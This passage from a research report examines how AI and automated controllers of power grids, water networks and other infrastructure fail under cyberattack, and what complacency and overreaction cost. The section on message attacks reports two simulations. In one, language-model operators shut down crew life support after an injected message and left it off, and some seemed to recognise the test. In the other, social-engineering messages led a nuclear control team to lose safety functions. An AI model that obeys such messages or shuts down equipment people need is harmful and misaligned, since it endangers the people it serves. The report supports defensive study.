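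In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán review studies in which delayed signals degraded or disabled AGC. They also trained an attacker, in a simulated three-area grid, to disturb the frequency as much as possible without setting off an alarm. The attacker pushed the frequency past critical limits and evaded two standard detectors. One monitors the area control error, which AGC calculates from the readings the attacker has altered. The other compares the readings with a mathematical model of the grid, but the attacker knew that model. Detectors that the researchers trained with machine learning caught the attacks much better than either.

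A fault in Europe had a similar effect in the same week as the Florida incident. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, traces it to a failed communication line. Readings from four power lines between Germany and Austria froze at an export of 723 MW. Germany's wind output then fell, and the real flow became an import of up to 330 MW. AGC kept calculating a surplus and cut generation that the area needed. This left the area short by up to 1,000 MW, although the area control error looked normal throughout.

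State estimation for those lines was correct because it drew on other measurements, but AGC used the frozen readings directly. The frequency across continental Europe stayed slightly too low for 44 hours, by 0.03 hertz (Hz) on average, instead of swinging as it does in the table.

### When protection completes the harm

When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Low-frequency demand disconnection, known in North America as underfrequency load shedding, is meant to prevent this. Relays measure the frequency locally and cut off blocks of customers in stages until the remaining supply can meet demand. FRCC (2008), Florida's grid reliability council at the time, describes a disturbance in which a long-lasting fault caused frequency swings. The first of nine load-shedding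 stages operated, and customers from the south to the centre of the state lost power.

The European fault led to a milder form of disconnection. Frequency there often dips on the hour, when power stations switch to new market schedules. At 21:02 on 10 January, a large dip combined with the AGC error to lower the frequency to 49.808 Hz, below the normal 50 Hz. This triggered an automatic scheme in France that cut about 1,700 MW of industrial demand within 30 seconds.

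False data sent to a control room can't trigger a relay that measures the frequency itself. To trigger one, an attacker would need to cause a real drop in frequency, for example by making many devices change the power they draw or supply at the same time. Grid batteries are suited to this because they can switch from charging to discharging in under a second. Normally they steady the grid by discharging when the frequency drops and charging when it rises. If many charged at once during a drop, they would deepen it.

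The relays would then be working correctly when they disconnected customers, because the shortage would be real. The batteries, or whatever controls them, would have overreacted. Rafael Narezzi, chief executive of the London firm Centrii, says "the system does the damage, not the attacker". In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, he points out that a fairly small number of cloud platforms control batteries for many owners. The login used to trade a battery's output also controls its power flow.

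The mechanism follows from how grids work, but Centrii's estimate of the risk depends on assumed rates of compromise, attacker improvement and battery growth. Its simulation gives a 92% chance of at least one attack affecting a million or more people by 2031. No such attack has happened. Help Net Security also points out that two of the firm's estimates of the effort required differ by about a factor of a hundred, and that the firm doesn't reconcile them.

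*Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) proposes a learned defence against a related attack, in which false temperature readings make air conditioners change how much power they draw. When the defence detects the manipulation, it adjusts the thresholds at which voltage protection acts. This could prevent needless disconnections, but an attacker may also try to move thresholds that software can change, and a wrong threshold could make the protection complacent.

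### Cyber defences that disconnect healthy machines

Software that responds to intrusions can also overreact by shutting down or isolating computers that nobody has attacked. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines while simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used remote desktops. The defenders could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

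Each defender received a penalty for machines that the attacker controlled and for machines that the defender itself had made unavailable. One version of the attacker kept to a direct route, and the other explored widely. The table gives average penalties with staff at work and shows the part due to the defender's own actions in brackets.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
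| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Fixed rule: acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Learned | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Learned, with false alerts in training | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

Every automated defender did worse than doing nothing against the direct attacker, largely because ordinary office work set off alerts. Without the simulated staff, the learned defender's cost was 6,307, less than half its cost with them. Adding false alerts to the training helped considerably, and this defender did better than doing nothing against the exploring attacker.

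Only five people took part, and the ranking depends on how heavily the scenario weights availability. The experiment also used an office-type network with no physical equipment. Operators of industrial networks usually put continuous operation first, so a needless disconnection could matter even more there. The attacker did not forge alerts to provoke the defender, but one who knew what triggered its responses could try.

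An early version of the isolation command cut machines off from the monitoring system as well as from the rest of the network. The defender then received no more alerts from any machine it had isolated, so its overreaction made a complacent failure possible.

### Can staff simply undo it?

Staff usually notice an overreaction and can often reverse it, for example by restarting a turbine or reconnecting an isolated computer. The French factories had contracts that allowed for interruptions, and the frequency returned to its normal range in under eight minutes. According to ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), the security of the power supply was never in danger.

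Finding the cause took much longer. On the afternoon of 10 January, engineers at the German operator checked AGC's inputs. The main and backup values agreed because both were copies of the same frozen reading. That night the engineers phoned neighbouring operators to compare figures. These matched too, because the German figures came from other instruments that were working properly. They found the error the next morning. ENTSO-E reports that operators have since introduced ways to detect frozen readings. Determining whether an attack caused a failure can take even longer. After Spain's grid collapsed in April 2025, an expert panel took 11 months to conclude that there had been no cyberattack, and some power plants had no recordings to give it.

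Undoing the action may achieve little until someone finds the false reading. The Florida turbine's controls reopened the valves every few seconds, then closed them again. Other plants took generators off automatic control to protect them from the swings, and some grid operators considered shutting down larger generators.

An overreaction can also use up the reserves a grid needs for the next emergency. At the low point on 10 January, nearly all of Europe's fastest reserves were in use. Another large disturbance at that moment could have forced operators to cut off more customers, and an attacker could time a disturbance for such a moment.

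Smaller overreactions may go unnoticed. If a controller charges a building's battery at the wrong times or runs a factory during expensive hours, the only sign may be a higher electricity bill.

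## How have AI controllers held up under attack in tests?

One bad decision by a controller may do no harm, because a later decision can correct it or the system can absorb it. Researchers have therefore run AI controllers through simulated days or weeks of attack to see what happens to the whole grid or plant. Many of these tests record only whether the system survived, which isn't enough to distinguish complacent failures from overreactive ones, since a blackout can result from doing too little or from doing the wrong thing forcefully.

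### Attacks that disable equipment

In the Learning to Run a Power Network contest, programs operate a simulated grid. At each five-minute step, they can reconnect lines at substations or change what power stations produce, to keep every line within its limit. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked controllers that had won or placed in the 2020 contests. Their attacker was also a learned program, rewarded for lowering the controller's score. It disconnected power lines, one at a time and at most once every 50 steps, but did not alter the readings. The researchers let it choose from only about a sixth of the lines and excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

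Each test lasted up to three simulated days. On a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, one winner, the KAIST agent, kept the power on for an average of 61.5 hours when there was no attack. It lasted 4.6 hours when lines were cut at random and 2.9 hours when the trained attacker chose the lines. The other winner, the PARL agent, ran its own grid for the full 72 hours without an attack but lasted only 35 minutes against the trained attacker.

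That attacker could read the controller's internal parameters, but a version without this access also did severe damage. The researchers trained this version against the third-placed Nanyang agent, then tested it on both that agent and the KAIST agent. It cut the Nanyang agent's survival time from 37.6 hours to 15.5, and the KAIST agent's from 65.8 hours to 9.8, although it had not trained against the KAIST agent. The KAIST agent lasted longer than the Nanyang agent in normal conditions but failed sooner under this attack, so a contest that ranks controllers by ordinary performance could favour the more vulnerable one.

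Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent while their attacker cut lines. Its survival time under the trained attack rose from 3.8 hours to 27.8, and it survived every test that had no attack, which it had not done before. Retraining against random line cuts gave no such protection. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable, but the grid still lost power under the retrained controller well before the three days were up. The test also used the same attacker as the training, and a new attacker trained against the improved controller might do more damage.

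These controllers are now mostly of historical interest, and newer tests often include an attacker from the start. In the 118-bus test from *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can disconnect up to three lines per step, at most one in each of three areas, and the controller can respond in all three at once.

An attacker can also take over the devices that support a grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage* (2023) describes a learned controller that adjusts the uncompromised batteries and solar inverters to offset the compromised ones. The laboratory based its scenario on Ocracoke Island in North Carolina, which depends on a single line to the mainland. The attacker switched off all the batteries on one of the grid's three phases, the separate circuits that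 together carry alternating current. This made the voltage differ between phases, which can overheat motors. In one experiment, the controller reduced the imbalance by about a percentage point without reducing the power that the remaining batteries supplied.

These experiments used live measurements from real solar panels and Tesla batteries. The batteries could not make the voltage adjustments that the controller ordered, so the laboratory simulated those adjustments on a 37-node network.

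A separate red team led by Siemens played the attacker, working entirely in simulation. The team's software searched for attacks that would disconnect customers, make voltages oscillate or unbalance the phases. It found some that the controller could not counter, including one that kept changing the settings of the hijacked devices. The controller did worse when the attack or the network differed from those in its training. The laboratory concluded that the controller should work if trained separately for each network, but many utilities lack the computing power for that.

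When the hijacked devices were spread fairly evenly across the network, the controller coped until they made up about 40% of capacity. Beyond that, the remaining devices had too little capacity to cancel the attack completely, which is a physical limit rather than a controller error.

Pan and colleagues recorded blackouts and operating costs, so their results show the overall loss but not the kind of mistake that caused it. In one case they illustrate, the original controller let a second line overload after the first was cut, which looks like too weak a response. The Berkeley tests measured how much of the imbalance remained, so they could detect a complacent failure even when nothing collapsed. Because the damage was always real in both projects, neither could show whether a controller would react to a false alarm.

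### Attacks that falsify readings

False readings can push a controller towards complacency or overreaction. Tjhay and colleagues tested a controller on a 14-bus grid in runs of up to 28 simulated days, using the same simulation software as the contest. They altered the controller's inputs but not the grid itself.

The tests measured robustness by comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs on total reward, survival time and the number of changed decisions. Another measure, reward per action, divides the total reward by the number of actions the controller took. It falls when a controller takes needless actions, even if the grid stays up. The tests measured resilience by how far performance dropped and how long it took to recover.

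Three programs disturbed the controller's inputs. The first imitated ordinary faults by blanking or distorting single readings at random, for 30 minutes on average. The second altered every reading at every step, by up to 10%, to make the controller's preferred action look worse. The third learned when to attack and what to change. The table compares the results with those of undisturbed runs.

| Disturbance | Total reward and survival time | Reward per action | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
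|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Mostly above 90% of normal | Much lower | 6 to 34, depending on the fault rate |
| Constant small changes | Above 90% of normal | Above 120% of normal | 2 |
| Learned timing | Below 30% of normal | Below 30% of normal | 53 |

Random faults made the controller take more actions for the same result, which suggests mild overreaction, though some of the extra actions may have repaired earlier mistakes. The constant changes had the opposite effect. If total reward stayed about the same while reward per action rose by 20%, the controller took about five actions for every six in a normal run. Tjhay and colleagues treat this as a sign of resilience. It could also be the beginning of complacency, although it did the grid little harm in this test.

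The attacker that chose when to strike did far more harm, even though about 95% of the controller's decisions stayed the same. The grid also recovered more slowly, taking 3.7 days to get from its least normal state to its most normal one under this attack, compared with about a day after random faults. Those times may overstate the problem, because a grid can return to acceptable operation long before it reaches its most normal state.

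The result also depends on what the attacker could do. Besides making small changes, the attacker could replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a basic plausibility check might reject. Tjhay and colleagues did not set a pass mark for any of their measures and left the question of what counts as safe to later work with grid operators.

A test on a water network comes closest to measuring the two failures separately. In *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Salaorni trained a controller to switch two pumps on and off so that two tanks neither ran dry nor overflowed. Each test lasted a simulated week. The attacker falsified a tank's level four times, for 18 hours each time. Three of the false readings showed a tank as almost empty, which can make the controller pump too much and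 cause an overflow. The fourth showed a tank as almost full, which can make it pump too little and cause a shortage.

Salaorni recorded the share of customers' demand that the network met and the risk of overflow. The standard controller trained only on weeks without attacks. The informed controller trained on weeks with and without attacks, and it also received a perfect alarm that showed when an attack was under way but not which tank it affected.

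| Water demand | Standard controller, no attack | Standard controller, attack | Informed controller, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 86.4% met, high overflow risk | 86.4% met, high overflow risk | 95.3% met, low overflow risk |
| Low | 86.4% met, high overflow risk | 86.3% met, high overflow risk | 94.7% met, low overflow risk |
| Medium | 85.9% met, moderate overflow risk | 86.0% met, moderate overflow risk | 93.1% met, low overflow risk |
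| High | 85.4% met, low overflow risk | 85.4% met, low overflow risk | 90.2% met, very low overflow risk |

The attack seems to have made no difference to the standard controller, but this is poor evidence of robustness. The controller had been trained on only 50 simulated weeks and tended to keep the pumps running even when the tanks were full, so it was already performing poorly and false tank levels could do little to make it worse. Salaorni also warns that the falsified data made the supply figures under attack unreliable.

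The informed controller did better under attack than the standard one did without an attack, so most of its advantage probably came from a better general pumping strategy and not from the alarm. Salaorni did not test it in a week without an attack, but observed that it seemed to ignore the attacks altogether. Murillo, Salaorni and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks* that their controller met demand without overflowing the tanks. In the thesis, only the informed version did this, and it relied on a perfect alarm, which no real utility has.

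### Attacks that use messages

An attacker can mislead a language-model operator without altering any measurements. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all using the same language model, ran the plant: a senior operator with the final say, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. High-impact actions also needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor.

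The attacker posed as an outside body, a manager or a supplier, or spoke through a compromised assistant that the team might consult. It could send up to ten messages in a session and adapt each one to the team's response. The simulator tracked six safety functions, including controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and containing radioactive material. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of the six.

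The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, every model faced the same 149 recorded attacks. In the other, an attacking model wrote new messages for each of two models, in about 570 sessions per model. The table shows how often the plant lost a safety function.

| Model | Recorded attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |
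| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate against recorded attacks but the higher rate of the two models tested against fresh ones. The fresh attacks are the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because recorded attacks cannot adapt to the model being tested. The researchers also dropped recorded sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Since almost all successful attacks succeeded within the first three messages, this probably removed some of the quickest successes and may have lowered the failure rates against recorded attacks.

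The recorded attacks are more useful for comparing where the models fail. Fifty of the 149 worked against at least one model, but none worked against all four. Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of the four models, each with a veto, would have stopped all 50. They call this an upper bound, since an attacker could learn to target the panel. One mistaken model could also veto a necessary emergency action, a risk that the benchmark does not measure.

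The effect of other safeguards depended on the model. Turning on all ten optional safeguards reduced GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate went from 36.4% to 38.5%. The models differed most when the safety adviser was added to a team that started from normal operation with all ten safeguards on. GPT-5.4 mini's failures fell from 15 in 72 sessions to one, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 24 to 31. Among requests from people falsely claiming authority, the Haiku adviser approved many that the GPT adviser had rejected, according to the logs.

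Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can help one model and harm another. The evidence for harm is weak, because a rise from 24 to 31 could easily be chance. The evidence is much stronger that a defence can work well with one model and fail to help another. A utility that changes the model behind its assistant therefore can't assume that its old defences will still work.

NRT-Bench measures only total loss, so it does not separate a team that ignored a real problem from one that took a harmful action. A needless shutdown that left all six functions intact would not count as a failure. Half of the fresh-attack sessions began with a coolant leak, which could have led to some losses even without an attack, but Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for attack-free runs.

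*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) also recorded what the operator did after a harmful action. In the study, a language model runs the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar base with a crew of four. The job is similar to running public infrastructure in that the model reads instruments and adjusts equipment to keep a physical process within safe limits.

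The model had instructions to keep the crew alive and worked for up to 24 four-hour shifts. The readings were accurate throughout, and the plant was stable unless the model changed something. From the seventh shift, the model also received a message with the readings, containing an argument that the duty did not apply to this operator. Habdank also varied how much the instructions told the model to trust the channel that carried the message. The table shows how many runs led to a shutdown of life-support equipment and how many of those shutdowns lasted to the end.

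| Model | Trusted channel | Message from a peer | Unverified channel | Trust not specified | Still off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 6 | 29 of 29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 12 | 23 of 48 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 24 | 0 of 1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 did not shut down life support in any of 13 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 shut it down in 5 of 10, but a setup error makes its results for the different channels hard to compare.

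These runs could include both failures, one after the other. Switching off equipment that the crew needed was an overreactive failure, because nothing in the plant called for action. Leaving it off while carbon dioxide built up was a complacent failure. The models differed more in the complacent failure than in the overreactive one. GPT-5.6 switched the equipment back on at least once in 39 of its 48 runs with a shutdown, and did so more often when carbon dioxide was high. The Grok models switched it back on in only 1 of 36. In some runs, the model later switched the equipment off again. The whole crew died in 30 runs.

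Habdank ran two controls. In the first, 38 full-length runs without an attack, no model shut down life support. One crew member died, but the simulator includes occasional random deaths. In the second, the model received a similar message with a request to skip a redundant check, which could not hurt anyone. Models that gave special weight to human life should have refused the lethal request more often than the harmless one, but none did so to a statistically significant degree. On the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 left life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 runs, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17.

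That comparison is suggestive at best, because the model could check the claim behind the harmless request against its own instructions but not the claims behind the lethal one, and Habdank had spent longer refining the lethal messages. The effect of the channel is clearer. Grok 4.7 obeyed a message in all six runs when it came through the trusted channel and in none of six when the identical text came from a peer.

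In 70 of the 90 runs with a shutdown, the model acted before any equipment was mentioned in the message. A filter that looks for dangerous commands in incoming text would have found none at that point, but a check on the action itself could still have stopped it.

GPT-6 did far better than GPT-5.6, but Habdank reused the attack that had worked on GPT-5.6 without adapting it to GPT-6. Newer models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Where the model's reasoning was available, Habdank counted the runs in which it mentioned a simulation before the attack began. There were 54 such runs out of 72 for Grok 4.7 and 11 out of 140 for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 was not safe even when its reasoning had mentioned a simulation, since those runs included five of its six shutdowns on the trusted channel. The GPT models cannot be compared in this way because GPT-5.6 returned no record of its reasoning.

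Differences between companies' models are less reliable than differences between channels. Habdank chose messages that had worked during development, mostly against Grok, and usually gave the GPT and Grok models different messages. Many conditions also had only six runs, and a model that never fails in six runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 39%.

### How far the results reach

These percentages are not estimates of what would happen in a real control room. The largest power networks tested have about 120 buses, compared with 2,000 in the synthetic Texas grid described earlier, and NRT-Bench reduces a nuclear plant to 14 measurements and some text. A real system also has protection equipment, spare capacity and staff, any of which might stop an attack that succeeds in a simulator.

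Some assumptions in these experiments favour the attacker. Pan and colleagues' strongest attacker could read the controller's parameters, Tjhay and colleagues' could alter any reading, and Habdank's most effective messages arrived on a channel the model had been told to trust. None of the experiments tested how hard it would be to get that access at a working utility.

Other assumptions favour the controller. The retrained contest winner, the four models that faced recorded attacks and GPT-6 were all tested against attacks that nobody had adapted to them. Good results in these tests show that a known attack no longer works, but they are much weaker evidence about the next attack, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

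Results also go out of date quickly. The contest winners date from 2020, and companies have since replaced most of the language models. On the trusted channel, moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 cut shutdowns from 32 in 33 runs to 1 in 33. A later change of model could raise or lower the rate, so an operator would have to repeat the test after each change.

The largest gap in these tests is that they do not measure complacency and overreaction separately. A test that counts only disasters rewards excessive caution. A nuclear team that shut down the reactor after every suspicious message might never lose a safety function, and it would get a perfect score on NRT-Bench while producing hardly any electricity. A better test would include some runs in which false readings hide a real danger and others in which they falsely indicate one, with separate results for each. Salaorni's attacks included both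 kinds of false reading, but in the same week, with one set of results for the whole week. Habdank's runs contained a needless shutdown followed by a failure to correct it, but no equipment fault for the model to miss and no false emergency for it to react to. There is therefore little direct evidence on how much making a controller less prone to complacency makes it more prone to overreaction.

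## What does each failure cost, and when should a controller act on an alarm?

The more readily a controller acts on alarms, the fewer dangers it misses and the more needless actions it takes. How readily it should act depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each mistake does. On a power grid, a missed danger usually does so much more harm than a needless action that even alarms that are probably false are worth acting on. But if an attacker can generate enough false alarms, ignoring them may do less harm than acting on them.

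### What a missed danger costs

When a missed danger leads to a power cut, the main cost is usually the electricity that customers wanted and did not receive. Planners price it with the value of lost load, which is the estimated economic loss per unit of that electricity:

cost of a power cut = electricity not supplied × value of lost load

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, uses this calculation to judge how much a new storage project would add to security of supply (NESO, 2025). It simulates many years of weather and breakdowns, with and without the project, and multiplies the difference in average shortfall by the value of lost load.

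Researchers estimate this value by asking customers in surveys what they would pay to avoid a power cut, or accept as compensation for one, and dividing the answer by the electricity those customers would have used. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, has an estimate of £16,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), based on a 2013 report. Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025) adjusts this for inflation to £22,600 in July 2025 prices. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, published by the network companies' trade body, estimates £23,271 from a new survey.

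The new figure is close to the old one partly by coincidence. NERA found that customers want less compensation for a short power cut than they used to, perhaps because many of their devices now run on batteries. Customers also use less electricity, so the loss per MWh has hardly changed.

Dividing by electricity use can also make a worse power cut look less costly. Suppose a household would want £12 for an hour without power in winter, when it would have used 0.8 kilowatt-hours, and £8 in summer, when it would have used 0.4. The winter cut is worse for the household, but its value is £15,000 per MWh, against £20,000 for the summer one. NERA found this pattern in its own results and questions whether anyone should still quote the value per MWh.

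Long power cuts cost more than the formula suggests, because the surveys behind Ofgem's value covered only cuts of up to four hours. At that value, £22,600 per MWh, an average household loses £167 a day, or £835 over five days. Economic Insight estimates a five-day loss of £2,304 for a highly vulnerable household with an electric car charger. The extra covers lost heating, light, internet access and hot meals, as well as spoiled food, travel and disrupted work. Neighbours lose services too, and the study estimates that the closure of one supermarket costs £3,248 a day.

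Damaged equipment adds a repair bill and leaves the grid with less spare capacity until the repair is finished. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Some harms, such as illness from drinking water with too little chlorine, have no natural price per MWh.

The losses also spread, because water pumps, trains and phone networks need electricity. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. According to Insurance Journal, the scenario included disrupted water supplies and transport, deaths, and economic losses of up to a trillion dollars.

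More recent work suggests that an attack on that scale would be very hard to carry out. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 per person per day. Such a blackout would cause about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has so far. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. GovAI considers an attack causing $10 billion in damage considerably easier.

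### What a needless action costs

Most needless actions are much cheaper than a blackout because customers keep their supply. A needless redispatch usually replaces cheaper electricity with more expensive electricity, and customers eventually pay the difference through their bills. If the operator curtails a wind or solar farm, ordering it to produce less than it could, the grid loses cheap electricity and may burn fuel to replace it.

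A needless shutdown costs the plant's owner the sales it would have made. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, a break-in by Iranian hackers caused a British power plant to shut down for four days in July 2026. If other plants can fill the gap during such a shutdown, the country's loss is mainly the extra cost of running them. The value of lost load applies only if customers lose power, as they do when a controller sheds load needlessly.

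Restarting infrastructure can be harder than shutting it down. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. It shut down its whole pipeline as a precaution, although the attackers are not known to have reached the pipeline's control systems. By the time it began restarting the pipeline five days later, many filling stations in the south-east had run dry, partly because of panic buying. The US pipeline safety regulator later alleged that poor preparation for a manual restart had made the disruption worse.

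Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, a small part of the total harm. Surnow's *Who Pays?* makes the same point about ransomware in general, since victims also face disruption, legal fees, recovery costs and damage to their reputation.

The decision to shut down the Colonial pipeline resembles an overreactive failure, although people made it rather than an AI controller. As far as anyone knows, the pipeline's controls were working and did not require a shutdown. But the company could not be sure of that at the time and had reason to fear that the ransomware would spread, so the decision may have been reasonable.

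Smaller overreactions can add up even when no single loss is large enough to notice. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) simulates an attack on a water network whose software schedules the pumps to minimize cost. For about five hours, the attack changed a few flow and demand readings by up to 5%, and neither the physical checks nor the intrusion detector caught it. The false readings made a pump run at less efficient settings, and operating costs over 24 hours rose by 62.74%.

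That percentage is probably too high for a real utility. The simulated software could run pumps at any speed, even close to zero, while real utilities set limits to protect their pumps. On a smaller test network, attacks consistent with the laws of physics raised costs only modestly. In a more cautious example from Albustami and Taha, a large city spends hundreds of thousands of dollars a day on pumping. An unnoticed attack that raised the bill by 5% could cost that city millions of dollars a year.

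Needless actions also reduce staff's trust in the controller. Staff who have seen it shut down healthy equipment several times may switch it off, an effect that financial accounts rarely include.

### When acting is worth the cost

The power line with the 100 MW limit shows how to weigh these costs. The prices here are illustrative. If the controller misses an overload, a relay disconnects the line and customers lose 200 MWh of electricity. At £10,000 per MWh, the loss is £2 million. If the controller redispatches when the line is not overloaded, it wastes £40,000.

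Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the controller knows. C_miss is the extra cost of missing a real danger compared with acting on it, and C_false is the cost of acting when there is no danger. The two choices then have these expected costs:

expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the rule:

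act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

For the power line, the threshold is 40,000 / 2,040,000, or about 2%, so the controller should redispatch even if there is a 97% chance that nothing is wrong.

The threshold depends on both the prices and the action. At £22,600 per MWh, a miss costs £4.52 million and the threshold falls to about 0.9%. The threshold rises if the only remedy is load shedding, which disconnects some customers and, in this example, costs £500,000 whether or not the danger is real. A miss still costs £2 million, but acting would have cost £500,000, so C_miss is the difference, £1.5 million. The threshold is then 500,000 / 2,000,000, or 25%. A single alarm might therefore justify redispatch but not load shedding, and a controller that uses one threshold for every action will be too cautious with some and too quick with others.

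The probability that an alarm signals real danger depends on how often dangers occur as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose the controller checks the line every five minutes, or about 100,000 times a year, and the line is in danger at 100 of those checks. The detector catches 95% of the dangers and gives a false alarm at 1% of the other checks.

Suppose an alarm system raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, and misses five dangers. An alarm then has only an 8.7% chance of being real, but the controller should still act on it because that is well above the 2% break-even point. The five missed dangers cost £10 million and the 999 needless actions about £40 million, whereas ignoring every alarm would cost £200 million. False alarms account for most of the remaining cost, even though each costs only about £40,000, because safe moments are so much more common than dangerous ones.

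### How false alarms lead to complacency

An attacker can worsen these odds by hiding real dangers, which lowers the detection rate, or by making safe conditions look dangerous, which raises the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens if the controller keeps acting on every alarm.

| Situation | Dangers missed | Cost of misses | Needless actions | Cost of needless actions | Chance that an alarm is real |
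|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | £10m | 999 | £40m | 8.7% |
| Detection falls to 50% | 50 | £100m | 999 | £40m | 4.8% |
| False alarms rise to 5% | 5 | £10m | 4,995 | £200m | 1.9% |

Hiding half the dangers raises the total cost from £50 million to £140 million, but the controller should still act on the alarms it gets. In this example, acting on alarms saves money until detection falls to about 20%.

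If an attacker's extra false alarms raise the false-alarm rate to 5%, the chance that an alarm is real falls just below the 2% threshold for acting. Responding to alarms prevents £190 million of losses but leads to needless actions costing about £200 million. An operator who wants the lowest cost should now ignore the alarms, even though the detector still catches 95 of the 100 real dangers. The attacker has made the operator complacent by provoking overreaction, without hiding any real dangers.

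The gap between £190 million and £200 million is small, so the result is sensitive to the prices. With a value of lost load of £22,600, responding to the alarms would still be cheaper than ignoring them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and would remain so until the rate reached nearly 11%. A utility that underestimates the value of lost load will therefore start ignoring its alarms at too low a false-alarm rate.

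Staff may stop responding well before that point because they run out of time. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them. In the example, the attack increases the number of alarms from about three a day to nearly 15. If staff can investigate only five a day and can't tell which are real, they will reach about a third of the alarms and catch about 32 of the 100 dangers in a year, even though nobody has decided to ignore an alarm or made the detector less sensitive.

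Changing the detector does not remove the trade-off. Albustami and Taha compared two detectors on a simulated water network. One combines all the mismatches between readings into a single number, while the other tracks each sensor separately and adds up its deviations over time. Tracking each sensor gave the attacker less room to falsify readings, but it caused more false alarms and took more work to set up.

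A cheaper response helps more directly. Suppose a £4,000 precaution, such as asking a power station to stand ready, protected the line as well as redispatch. The threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and a year of false alarms at the 5% rate would cost £20 million instead of £200 million. The attacker would need to cause about ten times as many false alarms before the controller would do better to ignore them.

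### When the attacker chooses the odds

The threshold rule works well for ordinary faults because engineers can estimate their frequency from past records. Unlike a corroded sensor, an attacker might change behaviour when someone adjusts the detector. The 95% detection rate in the example therefore applies only to the dangers or attacks in the tests that produced it.

*Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (Lakshminarayana, Teo and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a controller that estimates the state of a system from noisy readings. A detector compares each new reading with the expected one. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the controller applies reactive mitigation by subtracting a correction meant to remove the false part of the reading. The attacker knows how the system works, including the threshold, and tries to make the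 controller's estimate as wrong as possible.

Small changes to the readings escape the detector but do little damage. Large ones usually set off the alarm, and the controller then removes them. The most damaging attack is therefore somewhere in between. In a simple example with one reading, the attack that did the most immediate damage was about three times the typical measurement error, and the detector caught it 30% of the time. A test with only large attacks would have shown a much higher detection rate, but this attacker would have had no reason to use them.

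The best attack changes whenever the defender changes the threshold or the correction. If the defender makes the detector more sensitive, the attacker can switch to smaller manipulations, while the extra false alarms continue. An attacker can also choose when to strike, so the frequency of past dangers may be little help in predicting future ones.

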